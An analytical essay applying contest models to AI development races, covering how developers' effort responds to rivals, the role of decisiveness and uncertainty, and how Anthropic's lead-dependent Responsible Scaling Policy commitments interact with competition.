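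That makes it harder for one careful developer to reduce the overall risk. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the risk of disaster is 10 percent if A wins and 20 percent if anyone else does, which makes the overall risk 16.0 percent. If A adopts a policy that halves the risk of disaster if it wins, the overall risk would fall to 13.9 percent if the odds of winning stayed the same. But the policy also makes A less likely to win, so the overall risk falls only to 15.4 percent. The shift in odds cancels almost three quarters of the benefit, compared with about a quarter in the two-sided example.

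### Committing first without an odds-on rival

Dixit also found that in a contest with many players, a player will commit to more effort than it would make in simultaneous play if none of its rivals is more likely than not to win. The rivals all respond by cutting back, which adds to the player's gain from extra effort.

This applies to the weakest developer as well as the strongest. If C commits first, its best choice is 21.9 units instead of 15.2, and its expected payoff rises from 5.3 to 5.6. If A commits first, it chooses 48.4 units, about twice its effort in simultaneous play, and its payoff rises from 16.4 to 19.6. A then has a 68 percent chance of winning, so the contest now has an odds-on favorite.

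An underdog facing a single favorite could gain by publicly committing to slow down, because the favorite would then relax, but C can't gain that way because A and B would both speed up. In a close field, a developer that commits to slowing down therefore gives up some expected winnings and needs another reason to do it, such as lower risk.

### Two national blocs

Suppose A and C are in one country and B is in another. With the efforts in the first table, A or C wins 66 percent of the time. But if each company chooses its own effort and cares only about its own chance of winning, grouping them by country doesn't change their behavior, and A and C still both speed up when B slows down.

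The answer changes if a government directs A and C together and cares only that one of them wins. Suppose a win by either is worth 100 to the government, no more than winning was worth to A alone. The two companies stop competing with each other, so their combined effort falls from 39.3 to 24.9, while B's rises from 20.2 to 22.4. The first country is now the favorite, with a 53 percent chance of winning. If B's costs then rise by 25 percent, the combined effort of A and C falls slightly, from 24.9 to 24.3.

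If the government values a win at 180, perhaps because it cares about national power as well as profit, it has a two-thirds chance of winning. The same increase in B's costs then lowers the bloc's effort from 40.0 to 36.7, though B's slowdown made both A and C work harder when they chose their own effort.

Finding a favorite therefore requires knowing who decides how much effort to make and whether they care which domestic company wins, as well as how many companies each country has. A government that funds one national project resembles the bloc in this example. If a country's companies compete for customers and investors, the race is closer to the three-developer contest, even if officials describe it as one between countries.

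### A technical lead is not a probability of winning

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" in his 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In such a field, a company could be the clear technical leader without being an odds-on favorite.

How much a lead helps depends partly on luck. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race with the logistic curve and call the curve's steepness, $m$, "decisiveness". When $m$ is high, a small lead in performance is usually enough to win. They expect $m$ to be low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when the technology is a new version of an existing one.

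The table shows the chance of winning for a developer whose performance is 0.1 units ahead of every rival's.

| Decisiveness | Against one rival | Against four equal rivals |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 55% | 23% |
| 6 | 65% | 31% |
| 20 | 88% | 65% |

The lead is the same in every row, but it makes the developer an odds-on favorite against four rivals only when decisiveness is high. A lead measured in months also isn't enough to determine the follower's chance of winning. The AI Futures Project scenario mentioned earlier puts the follower about six months behind, a gap that may be decisive if the race is almost over but may matter little if it has ten years to run.

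Comparing current models also leaves out what each developer will do next. A developer that is slightly behind may have more computing power on order, or may value winning more. Commercial success is a separate measure. Amodei writes, in an excerpt quoted in Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its "commercial lead" for its mission. Selling more than its rivals might help a company pay for research, but it doesn't show that the company has the best model or a better than even chance of winning.

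I doubt that any single AI company is an odds-on favorite. Against four equal rivals, it would need an 80 percent chance of beating each one, which is a lot to infer from a lead in current models. This could change if AI systems take over much of the research that produces their successors. A small lead could then grow quickly, which would make the race more decisive. A company that used to back off when its rivals pushed harder could then start responding with more effort of its own, even if its attitude to competition hadn't changed.

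### When nobody is sure who is ahead

So far each developer has known its position. Suppose instead that a developer with a value of 100 thinks its rivals' total effort is equally likely to be 11.1 or 50. Its best choice is 21.8 units of effort. It then hears that its rivals have increased their effort by a tenth.

If the developer knew that its rivals' effort had been 11.1, it would be the favorite and would raise its own effort from 22.2 to 22.7. If it knew that their effort had been 50, it would be an underdog and would cut its own from 20.7 to 19.2. Because it doesn't know, its reasons to raise and to cut its effort nearly cancel, and its effort falls only from 21.8 to 21.7. A developer that can't tell whether it is the favorite may therefore hardly react to its rivals.

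Uncertainty also affects how much danger developers accept. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states differ in research capability, and each chooses a safety level between zero and one. Each unit of safety reduces a state's performance by one unit. The winner deploys the technology successfully with probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that gives both states a payoff of zero. If deployment succeeds, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ measures enmity, or how much worse it is for a state if its rival wins.

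Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both capabilities are public. Knowing only one's own capability is never safer than knowing nothing, because a state cuts corners when it learns that it is weak.

When both capabilities are made public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close take more risks. If the better performer always wins, the leader's level of safety is the gap in capability divided by $\eta$, up to a maximum of one. With $\eta$ at 0.9, a leader 0.09 units ahead chooses a safety level of only 10 percent, while a leader 0.9 units ahead chooses complete safety.

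Suppose each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4. If $\eta$ is 0.9 and luck plays no part in who wins, the formulas give a 21 percent risk of disaster when capabilities are public and about 8 percent when they are private. The danger comes from close races when capabilities are public, and from races between two weak states, which are rarer, when they are private.

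Public information becomes the safer case when luck matters more. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' illustration, this happens once decisiveness falls below 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. A state that learns its rival is close then has less reason to cut corners, because doing so adds less to its chance of winning. *Racing to the Precipice* based its warning about knowing a rival's progress on a model in which the best performer always wins.

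Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with historical cases:

- In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The actual leader had been racing because it thought it was behind.
- In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, which showed the United States that it had underestimated its rival. President Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, then put more weight on the American program. The first American satellite followed four months later.

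These cases make the mechanisms plausible but don't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it. In the missile case, the supposed underdog also sped up instead of backing off. It may have thought the stakes justified the effort, or its leaders may have cared about more than their odds of winning.

In another version of the model, the loser's work can also cause a disaster. This seems realistic for AI because several companies test and deploy powerful systems. Each state then has less influence over the risk and less reason to be safe. The level of safety falls by 45 percent if $\eta$ is 0.9, neither state knows its capability, and the winner and loser affect the risk equally. The exception is when the states had more than enough reason to be completely safe before this change.

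AI developers may find it hard to judge their positions because a company's best model may not be one it sells. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. A rival that judged Anthropic only by its public models would then see no progress, even if Anthropic was improving its models internally. Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress suggests that not knowing how far others have progressed can also make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace.

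According to Scripps News, Amodei also called for risk assessments to cover the models that companies use internally, and for mandatory testing by government agencies or other outside organizations. A regulator could use such tests to learn which company is ahead, but it is less clear whether the regulator should tell the companies. If the race is close and a small lead is decisive, publishing the ranking could lead the companies to take more risks. An inspector could avoid this by reporting whether each company meets its safety obligations without revealing how capable its unreleased models are.

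### Commitments that depend on a lead

A company can also write its competitive position into its safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on February 24, contains a commitment for when the company is "in the lead". It applies if two conditions hold:

- Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model. The working definition is a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.
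- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model.

Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get one. The commitment ends once the company no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

Anthropic makes another commitment for when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay its own work until it can. If a single competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay its work.

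Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a higher level of capability, because admitting it could trigger very burdensome safeguards or a pause.

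The three-developer example partly supports Anthropic's argument. When A alone adopted a safety policy, its rivals sped up, and the shift in odds canceled most of the reduction in risk. But the field still slowed down overall, so the example doesn't support the stronger claim that one company's restraint achieves nothing. As in the two-sided case, the conclusion depends on the other developers being less careful than A.

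A lead condition limits how much a company can lose by slowing down, since it can speed up again when a rival approaches. It also gives rivals a reason to hide their progress, so that the leader keeps waiting. However, if Anthropic suspects that rivals are hiding their progress, it may lack the clear evidence that the commitment requires, and so would not delay in the first place.

This evidence is harder to get when there are many competitors. Suppose Anthropic has four, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of secretly being close to a highly capable model. The chance that none of them is close is only 66 percent. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

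The two commitments to delay also leave a gap: neither applies when one careless competitor is close behind, because Anthropic then lacks a clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. This situation is dangerous and probably common in a close race.

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. In April, it explained that it remains free to pause whenever it considers a pause appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require one (Anthropic, 2026). In the July 8 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company states that it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases outside the commitments, and the lead condition is the same as in February. The April clarification partly fills the gap, but rivals can rely much less on a promise to consider a pause than on a promise to pause.

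The February version used a threshold for automated research to define a highly capable model. The July version narrowed that threshold, so a model doesn't cross it if AI tools only keep overall progress from slowing down. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect a sudden acceleration. But if the lead condition still depends on this threshold, a leader whose AI does much of its research could avoid the commitment as long as overall progress stays steady.

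Anthropic has since made the pace of development a separate subject of its plans. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes an October 19 roadmap in which the company promises a policy framework on how quickly AI development should proceed.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei called the training delay a proactive step to improve safety rather than a response to a particular risk. So a company can slow down without first establishing that it is ahead.
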